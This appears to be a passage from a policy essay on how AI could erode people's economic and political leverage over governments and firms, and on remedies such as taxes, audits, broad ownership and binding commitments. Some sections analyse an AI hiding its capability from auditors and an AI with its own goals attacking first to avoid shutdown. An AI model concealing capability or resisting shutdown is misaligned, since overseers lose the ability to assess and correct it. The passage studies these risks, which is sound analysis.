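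This is a good but incomplete answer to Haber and Menaldo, because Andersen and Ross acknowledge they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change. If they are right, oil became politically important once governments received most of the money. For AI, it would then matter who collects the profits. A government that taxes a handful of AI companies still needs their cooperation, which it would not need if it owned the AI systems.

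The effect is also modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil accounts for about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984. They also cite research suggesting that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. Much of the worry about AI is that existing democracies will stop serving their citizens, and the oil evidence gives this little direct support. Smith and Waldner observe in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while growing rich partly on natural resources, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

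### What happened when a city began to collect taxes

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of taxes from other differences between governments. An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo did this on a small scale. In 2016, a provincial government began to collect property tax from ordinary residents of Kananga, a large city where almost nobody had paid it before. The government randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighborhoods to visit. In those neighborhoods, collectors went door to door, registered each owner and asked for payment on the spot. Elsewhere, owners still had to go to the tax office to pay.

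*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) compared the two groups of neighborhoods an average of eight months later. The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average person roughly a day's household income in travel and lost time.

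At the meetings, most comments were demands for better services or a more open government in return for paying tax in future. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," one resident complained, before asking why people should pay. Participation was correlated with being registered as a taxpayer, but not with having paid. This suggests that people used the tax they had not yet paid as leverage. That cannot be the whole explanation, because some people who had already paid also took part. Weigel also found that the campaign persuaded residents that their government was more capable than they had believed, which may have made it seem more worth influencing.

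The experiment measured what citizens asked for, but not what the government gave them. The ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, points out that researchers cannot tell from a first tax campaign whether people will stay as engaged once they are used to paying. The relevant case for AI is also the reverse, in which a government stops taxing people who have paid and voted all their lives. They would lose some bargaining power, but they might keep the habit of making demands and the institutions that let them do so.

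### Soldiers, police and officials

Even a rich government needs people to carry out its orders. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) collected data on the size of 13 great powers' armies between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew much larger in the 19th century, when railroads made it possible to move and supply them. In the late 20th century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made mass armies less desirable. The French Revolution, which many people credit with creating the citizen army, made little difference to how many people states mobilized.

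Governments may therefore have needed millions of soldiers only while a particular technology lasted. The study does not examine whether they treated people better during that time, but the end of conscription provides a rough test. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and many European countries followed after the Cold War. If the need for soldiers had been the main reason for voting rights and pensions, these should then have begun to disappear, but they did not. The same governments still needed most adults to work and pay taxes, though, which may have been reason enough to keep looking after them. AI could weaken the need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers at the same time.

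The comparison with oil fails for armies, because oil-rich states could buy better weapons but still needed people to use them, and even a small army contains people who can refuse an order. Ross found that countries with more oil spent more on their militaries but did not employ a larger share of their workers in them.

The shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil money on his armed forces. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of that income, and a few months later the army declared itself neutral instead of defending the government he had left behind. If obedient machines had run the oil fields and patrolled the streets, the public would have had neither form of leverage. A government with AI might therefore become more independent of its people than oil states have been. But the danger to countries such as the United States may be smaller than the history of oil states suggests,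 because few of those states had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived.

Officials can restrain a government in the same way, and replacing some of them with AI could greatly weaken that restraint. Suppose an unlawful order to evict a neighborhood needs the cooperation of 50 people, including clerks, lawyers, drivers and police officers. If each has a 2% chance of refusing and alerting the public, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance falls to about 10%, even though each remaining person is as likely to do so as before.

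### The fear of revolt

People can also gain political power by threatening to rebel. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modeled why elites in the 19th century gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In the model, the public can rebel only at certain times, such as during a slump. The elite could offer money to prevent a revolt, but the public knows the payments will stop when the danger has passed. The right to vote solves this problem because voters can insist on payment in quiet years too.

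For example, suppose that a rebellion would leave each member of the public better off by $60 a year, and that the elite can pay each of them at most $100 in any year. If people could rebel every year, the elite could prevent rebellion by paying them $60 annually and would not need to share power. Now suppose that they can rebel only one year in ten. The elite will pay only in that year, so even the full $100 averages $10 a year. People who think far enough ahead will rebel unless they get something more lasting. If the elite would lose everything in a rebellion, it will do better to let them vote, even if voters then demand $70 every year.

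A public that is dangerous only occasionally therefore needs the vote more than one that is always dangerous, and in this model is more likely to get it. The argument also depends on the vote outlasting the threat that produced it, since otherwise the vote would be worth no more than the elite's other promises.

In later versions of the model, the elite can suppress the public by force. If force costs $90 per person each year and sharing power costs $70, sharing power is cheaper. If automated surveillance and policing cut the cost of force to $20, the elite is better off refusing to share power, even if the public is just as angry and well organized.

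The Swing riots of 1830 are evidence that fear can influence an elite. English farm laborers smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. The riots broke out between the parliamentary elections of 1830 and 1831, and reform of the voting system was the main issue in the 1831 election. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won there in 1831. Reformers did better where voters had experienced the violence first-hand. Only 344,000 people could vote at the time, and the Great Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to others.

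Some voters near the riots may have acted out of sympathy for the laborers rather than fear, and local hardship could have caused both the riots and the support for reform. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, used the votes that members of Parliament cast on reform in March 1831 to examine public opinion and political self-interest alongside the threat of revolution. The laborers' leverage helped to change the law, but the Reform Act mainly gave the vote to middle-class men with property, and nearly all the laborers who had broken the machines remained without it.

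The British case may not be unusual. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. According to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), which reprints some of this research, riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change in African countries by 16.7 percentage points. Drought is a useful test because governments do not cause it. But it can also hurt a government in other ways, such as by reducing its revenue, so the riots may not explain the whole increase.

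Drought can cause riots partly because people who have lost their income risk less by challenging the government. Losing a job to automation might have the same effect. Automation could therefore make people more willing to revolt at the same time as it makes revolts easier to defeat.

### From taxing work to taxing machines

How much a state needs its people also depends on which taxes it collects. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood describe how the main source of revenue might change in two stages as machines take over work. The last column of the table is an inference from their account.

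| | Main tax | Supporting taxes | Who or what brings in the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Wages | Consumption, capital income | People with jobs |
| Machines do nearly all the work | Consumption | Capital income | People with money to spend |
| AI also uses much of what it produces | AI capital | None | The growing stock of machines |

A tax on wages can't raise much when wages are a small part of the economy. A 30% wage tax raises 16.5% of output when workers receive 55% of output, but only 3% when they receive 10%. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, so wealthy people who do no work also pay it.

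A government that lives on consumption taxes does not gain revenue by giving people money to spend. If a displaced worker receives $100 from the government and spends it all, a 25% tax on pre-tax prices returns $20, leaving the government $80 worse off. The government gains revenue overall only if people have another source of income, which in an automated economy would mostly be capital. Although everybody would pay the tax, the government's revenue would depend on the people who owned the machines.

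In the last stage, much of the economy's output no longer goes to human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood have in mind autonomous AI systems that use resources for their own purposes. An obedient AI could create the same problem if its owner reinvested everything. Brook would pay very little consumption tax because it would spend its profits on more machines.

Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly. They compare this to a harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow for later. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4% a year. If AI capital worth $1,000 grew by 10% a year before tax, the government would collect $40 in the first year. The capital would still grow by about 6% a year after tax, so the annual payment would double roughly every 12 years.

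People could live very well on such a harvest. However, the calculation assumes that the government wants to do what is best for them, and it leaves open why a government that no longer needed them would still want to.

Shifting taxes from wages to capital could also give the treasury a reason to oppose Alder. While the state relies on taxing wages, it gains when a retrained worker finds another job. If 100 retrained workers each pay $15,000 a year in tax, Alder's program brings in $1.5 million a year. That revenue disappears if employers no longer need people, whatever their training. With a tax on capital, the state would collect more from Brook, which grows faster. In the original example, Alder is 74% of Brook's size after 50 years, so it would pay 74% as much tax. A finance minister might then see Alder's promises as lost revenue and prefer to give the permit to Brook. Voters would have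 to overcome the state's interest in revenue, which today often works in their favor.

### People whom states support without needing their work

Governments spend a great deal on people who will never work again. Pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, and many people whose disabilities have always kept them out of work also receive state support. If states looked after people only for what they produce, it would be hard to explain why these payments have lasted so long.

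States probably support retired people partly because retirees vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. Voter support for public payments might even grow with automation, since more people would rely on them. But it protects recipients only while elections decide who governs, and that may not last.

Family ties may also protect pensioners, because a government that cut them off would anger their working children, who might have to support them. That protection could fade quickly if few people still had work that mattered. Suppose that each pensioner has four close relatives and that economic leverage is spread at random. If half of all adults have leverage, only 0.5^4, or about 6%, of pensioners have no relative with any. If 5% of adults have it, the proportion is 0.95^4, or about 81%. The real proportion would be higher still, because wealth and good jobs tend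 to run in families.

Some of the support must come from concern for others. Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much support this concern produces when the recipients have no vote in the donor country and few relatives there. Most rich countries give less than 1% of their national income. Their own citizens might receive more, since people usually feel more responsible for their compatriots. Even a small percentage can be enough. In the earlier example of a few generous owners, 1% of output was enough to support everybody else.

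Norway is the best-known example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. Before production began in the 1970s, it had held free elections for decades and had working courts, political parties and unions that could argue over the oil money. This fits the finding that oil has no average effect on existing democracies, so earlier institutions seem a better explanation than luck.

But Norway never became a state that could do without its people. By Ross's figures, fuel exports were 13% of its economy in 1995, less than a third of the proportion in Kuwait. His estimates imply that this would lower a country's score on the 10-point democracy scale by only about half a point, before counting the benefits of being richer. Norway also still taxed wages and needed teachers, engineers and police officers. Its history is good evidence that a healthy democracy can manage a windfall, but it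 doesn't show what would happen if people lost almost every other source of leverage as well. Courts and elections restrain a government because judges, officials and soldiers act on rulings and election results, and AI could take over those jobs.

### How to tell need from habit

Both explanations fit most of what has happened, because the states that treat their people best have nearly always needed them too. Countries where only one of these is true would be more informative. Guyana already held competitive elections when it began producing oil at the end of 2019, but it was much poorer than Norway had been when it started. If Guyana's elections remain competitive for decades and payments to people outside the workforce keep up with national income, that would suggest that voting can protect people even when the state gets most of its money elsewhere. If its governments become harder to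 remove as oil revenue grows, that would cast some doubt on the finding that established democracies are safe.

Pensions and disability benefits could provide an earlier sign in countries that automate quickly. Researchers would need to compare these payments with output per person, not just with prices. If output per person doubled while pensions rose by 20% after inflation, pensioners would be better off, but their pensions would have fallen by 40% relative to output per person. If this happened only where elections were weak, it would suggest that votes, rather than the state's economic need for people, protected them elsewhere.

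A city could also reverse the Kananga experiment by replacing a local tax with a grant in randomly chosen neighborhoods, then recording whether residents attended fewer meetings and whether officials repaired their roads less often. Road repairs matter more than attendance because a government can hold well-attended meetings and ignore what people say at them.

It would be harder to test what happens when a state no longer needs people to enforce its decisions. One could count how many people would have to cooperate before a government could cancel an election or stop a region's benefits, and track that number as AI takes over administration and policing. A long period without abuses would not be very reassuring if the government had nothing to gain from them. Stronger evidence would come from a government that lost an election or an important court case and accepted the result even though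 it had the machines to ignore it.

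## Whether present leverage can be turned into lasting obligations

Governments still need people to pay taxes and carry out orders, and most firms still need workers and customers. People could use this leverage while they have it to obtain laws, property or agreements that protect them later. But somebody would have to enforce those arrangements once people could no longer apply pressure through strikes, boycotts and votes.

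### Why a growing power cannot simply promise

The owners of AI might promise to share their future profits if the public lets them automate, and both sides may be sincere. But once the owners no longer need permission, they will gain by paying less, and the public will have no way to enforce the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Theorists of war use the same idea to explain why a declining country may attack a rising one even though peace would leave both better off.

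Mohseni analyzes the problem in two periods. If AI is obedient, the two parties are its owners and the public. After the first period, the public can stop the move to more capable AI and keep its current deal. If it allows the move, the two sides bargain again when the owners are more independent and more powerful. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| | Public | Owners |
|---|---|---|
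| Stop automation now | 40 | 60 |
| Continue and bargain again later | 20 | 280 |
| Continue under a binding promise | 60 | 240 |

Without a binding promise, the public stops automation, because stopping gives it 40 and it expects only 20 later if automation continues. Both sides would prefer the outcome in the last row. The owners would gladly promise 60 today, but the public knows they could gain 40 by breaking the promise later. Mohseni proves that if the owners can bind themselves in the first period, the public will stop automation only when continuing could not benefit both sides.

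The terms of a binding promise depend on when the parties negotiate it. While the public can still stop automation, it can refuse any deal that gives it less than 40, and the owners will accept any deal that leaves them more than 60. The public could therefore secure anything from 40 to 240. If it waits until automation is complete, it can no longer threaten to stop it, and the owners will agree to give it only 20, even if the contract is fully enforceable.

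Moderate goodwill from the stronger party may not help. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, if the stronger party cares nothing for the public's welfare, the public stops development in 65% of the later conditions considered, which leaves both sides worse off. If the stronger party gives that welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, the public does so in 86% of them. Moderate care improves the current deal, so the public has more to lose by letting it lapse. The problem disappears only when the weight exceeds about 0.995, though this threshold depends on how the model measures each side's payoff.

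The invented payoffs are also based on the assumption that stopping automation would preserve the public's current position. If other countries kept automating, a country that stopped might fall behind, leaving its public with a payoff of 15. The public would then accept a payoff of 20 to let automation continue, and its threat to stop would give it very little leverage even though employers still needed its work.

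### Rules that bind every competitor

A law could remove the need for a premium by requiring Brook to pay for retraining and human appeals, as Alder does. Both firms would grow 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than they would without these costs, and neither would gain on the other. This would work even if no customer cared how the firms behaved. Alder would also have a reason to defend the law, since repeal would put it back at a disadvantage.

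Brook would still prefer repeal, and it could cite competition from abroad as a reason. Suppose a third firm, Cove, operates from a country without the law and grows by 10% a year, while Alder and Brook grow by 8.5%. If all three start at the same size, Alder and Brook will each be about half Cove's size after 50 years.

The government could let Cove sell in its territory only if Cove followed the same rules throughout its business. If those sales produced 30% of Cove's growth, leaving the market would cut its growth from 10% to 7%, so Cove would do better to comply and grow by 8.5%. If they produced only 10%, leaving would cut its growth to 9%, and Cove would leave. Cove would comply only if the government controlled access to more than 15% of its growth.

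That 15% can include sales to automated firms. When household spending fell to 7% of output in the earlier example, a boycott threatened little of the economy, but a government could still control access to the other 93%. Law can therefore give people leverage that their spending no longer provides, as long as officials are willing to use it on their behalf.

A single world authority could reach every rival, but *The Intelligence Curse* warns that people would have no recourse if its ruler were corrupt or corruption entered when power changed hands. A group of countries with large markets would be less dangerous. They would not need to govern Cove's home country if together they mattered enough to Cove's growth.

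### What audits can secure

Brook might claim to follow a rule on retraining without doing so. Independent auditors could check its payroll and trace what happened to the workers it displaced. They could also submit test appeals to see whether a person reads them.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory. President Trump also signed a White House accord with six technology companies, dated September 29, 2026, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

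A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation and perhaps the government's favor. These are parts of the legitimacy premium, so the accord would weaken as the premium shrank. A rival that never signed would have even less to fear. A state law is enforceable in court and can cover companies that would never volunteer, but it cannot easily reach a foreign developer with no business in the state, and Congress could override it. Few companies are likely to get 15% of their growth from Illinois. They might still accept an audit there, because an audit costs much less than a year's pay for every displaced worker.

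Audits would help Alder only if they covered the treatment of workers and customers. A company could have excellent controls on its AI and still dismiss people without retraining them.

The auditors need protection too. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the group they watch, and an auditor whose income depends on Brook has a reason to be lenient. Audits can also encourage concealment. If the public would stop any highly capable AI, Mohseni shows that the AI gains by hiding its capability whenever hiding costs less than the expected value of continuing. If the AI is obedient, its owner would make that choice. Suppose continuing is worth $100 million to Brook, hiding costs $20 million, and auditors catch 30% of attempts. Hiding preserves $70 million on average, which is more than it costs, so Brook hides. To deter Brook, auditors would have to catch more than 80% of attempts,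 unless a court added a fine.

### Broad ownership

People could ask for property instead of promises. A government that still needed votes might give every citizen shares in AI companies, much like the investment accounts in Davidson's notes. Even then, courts would have to protect small shareholders.

Some evidence suggests that property can be safe without political power. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote in many elections. Governments seldom tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them.

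The same article describes a less reassuring case, in which Portuguese inquisitors particularly targeted rich Jewish traders because frightened people with money would pay to be left alone. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal, but the damage to trade did not protect the victims. Small shareholders whom nobody needed would be even easier targets, because seizing their shares would not disrupt trade.

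Citizens might be safer if they held the same kind of shares as wealthy investors instead of separate accounts, because canceling those shares would also hurt the investors, who have plenty of leverage. A government could still single out small shareholders with a special tax.

### Taxes on AI use

A tax could give people an income without making them shareholders. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers commonly charge by the token. *Position* proposes adding a percentage tax to that charge. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the money, even if it had no AI company of its own. A provider therefore could not avoid the tax by moving its data centers abroad.

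AI companies could try to avoid it by reporting fewer tokens than they had processed. *Position* would make the cloud company that runs the model responsible for checking, in up to three steps:

1. The cloud company compares the reported count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If it cannot verify the count, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model.
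3. If that also fails, the AI company must show outside auditors how the model produced its output.

*Position* acknowledges that the first two steps are unsolved technical problems, so governments would currently have to rely on the third. Companies are likely to resist that step to protect their trade secrets. Some companies own both the model and the computers that run it. *Position* would apply the same requirements to them, so they would be checking their own tax bills.

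Firms could escape the checks by running freely available models on their own machines. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but these ideas also need research. A tax on computing rather than tokens might be easier to audit, but it would fall by half if a provider found a way to produce the same answer with half the computing, while a tax on tokens would stay the same.

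The token tax exempts purchases by one business from another, to avoid discouraging investment. Smaller AI companies would also be exempt. In the earlier example, Alder's household sales rose from $60 million to $180 million while its total sales rose from $100 million to $1.8 billion. If Alder sold only AI services, a 10% tax would raise $6 million at first and $18 million later, but the tax would fall from 6% of Alder's total sales to 1%. The revenue could still support many people. However, Brook would pay almost nothing if it sold only to other firms, and the tax would not close the gap between Brook and Alder, because both would pay the same rate on the same kind of sale.

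Powerful countries might also block the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept their digital services taxes. *Position* therefore favors a coalition, noting that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

*Position* argues that governments should legislate before they lose their incentive to serve citizens. In response to worries about innovation, it also suggests that the tax could begin only once AI produces transformative growth or profits. Legislators can do both by passing the tax now with an automatic trigger. If they wait for the growth before voting, AI companies will have more money to oppose the tax, and officials may depend less on the people who want it.

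### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine want people to remain needed, so that owners keep treating them well out of self-interest. They cite a model by MacInnes and colleagues in which states can keep only the social arrangements that survive competition from other states. A new technology that makes a more humane society possible may still leave people worse off if it also makes a less humane society more competitive.

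Drago and Laine's remedy is to choose which technologies to build, an approach they take from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. They favor technologies that keep people economically relevant and prevent anyone from monopolizing AI, so that ordinary people can still create value and displace established elites. They also support better tools for coordination, but they expect AI to replace labor before those tools and the necessary institutions are ready.

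An employer that earns more from a dispatcher with an AI assistant than from AI alone will keep the dispatcher without being forced to. But if the dispatcher and assistant cost $1,200 a week and AI alone does the same work for $700, keeping the dispatcher requires a subsidy to cover the $500 difference or a law forbidding the cheaper system. It also requires officials who will maintain that subsidy or law.

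Developers would also have to agree to build tools for workers rather than replacements, because if even one built a replacement, employers everywhere could buy it. Still, delaying replacement would be valuable, because people can obtain better binding terms while owners still need them.

### Trade that enforces itself

Salib and Goldstein seek an arrangement that both people and AI systems would keep out of self-interest. Unlike the other proposals, theirs concerns AI systems with goals of their own. Current law treats such a system as property, so it can expect its owner to shut it down or reprogram it. The system therefore has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to attack it. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

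A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to punish it. Courts could enforce small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's illustrative model, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker, and each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more from peace than it could have from attacking.

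Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades required, but this is true only if the parties are patient enough. When later trades count for less, even an endless series has a limited value, equal to 3 divided by the discount per trade, which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06%. A party that trades daily could therefore discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer peace, while one that trades yearly would have to value next year almost as much as this one.

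They accept that the arrangement fails if people have nothing to offer, but they think it could be a long time before that happens. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour would lose $500 of work if she spent half an hour on her own tax return, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI short of computing chips could pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. This works because people do not need those chips to live. If energy were the scarce resource, feeding and housing the workers would use up what the AI was short of, and it would do better to take the energy for itself.

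Mohseni replies that rights sustain trade only while continuing to trade is worth more than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trading with people fall to zero as dependence on them ends. If each trade in the model were worth 0.003 instead of 3, it would take about 1.7 million trades to outweigh an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a law could forbid AI systems from improving at tasks that people do better. This would preserve a reason to trade, but the government would have to enforce that law too.

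Owners of obedient AI already have contract and property rights, so giving them such rights would change nothing. They have a reason to respect other people's rights as long as they profit from trading with those people. But that reason weakens as they need people less, so it cannot replace the leverage that people lose.

### What would make an obligation last

History offers no clear precedent for obligations that outlast all the leverage behind them. People kept the vote after the riots that helped win it had ended, but the governments that granted it still needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An obligation would need some other support to survive the loss of all these needs.

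An obligation to workers is more likely to outlast their leverage if someone who still has leverage gains by enforcing it. For example, a law could let one company sue another for skipping required retraining and keep part of the damages. Companies would then have a financial reason to police one another, even if the workers had no influence. This would require working courts, which owners will probably want anyway for their contracts with one another. But judges might enforce those contracts and ignore the retraining law. The duty would be harder to neglect if companies had to fulfill it to keep something their owners valued, such as a license to operate.

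A tax of 2% of output grows with the economy, while a fund fixed at $1 billion a year becomes trivial once the economy is large enough. If payments rise automatically, opponents have to win a repeal to stop the increases, but if each increase needs a new vote, the public has to keep winning with less leverage each time.

Making a law difficult to repeal would delay its repeal. If each new legislature has a 5% chance of repealing the law, it has about a 28% chance of surviving 25 legislatures. If a constitutional rule cuts the chance of repeal to 1% per legislature, the chance of survival rises to about 78%. The same rule would make mistakes in the law harder to correct, and a government that controls enforcement may ignore a law it cannot repeal.

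Mohseni mentions another possibility, building a constraint into the AI. Developers could train AI systems to refuse orders to falsify an audit or stop legally guaranteed payments. This would protect people only if owners could not remove the constraint or switch to a system without it, so someone would have to get competing developers to adopt and keep it before the public lost the power to insist on it.
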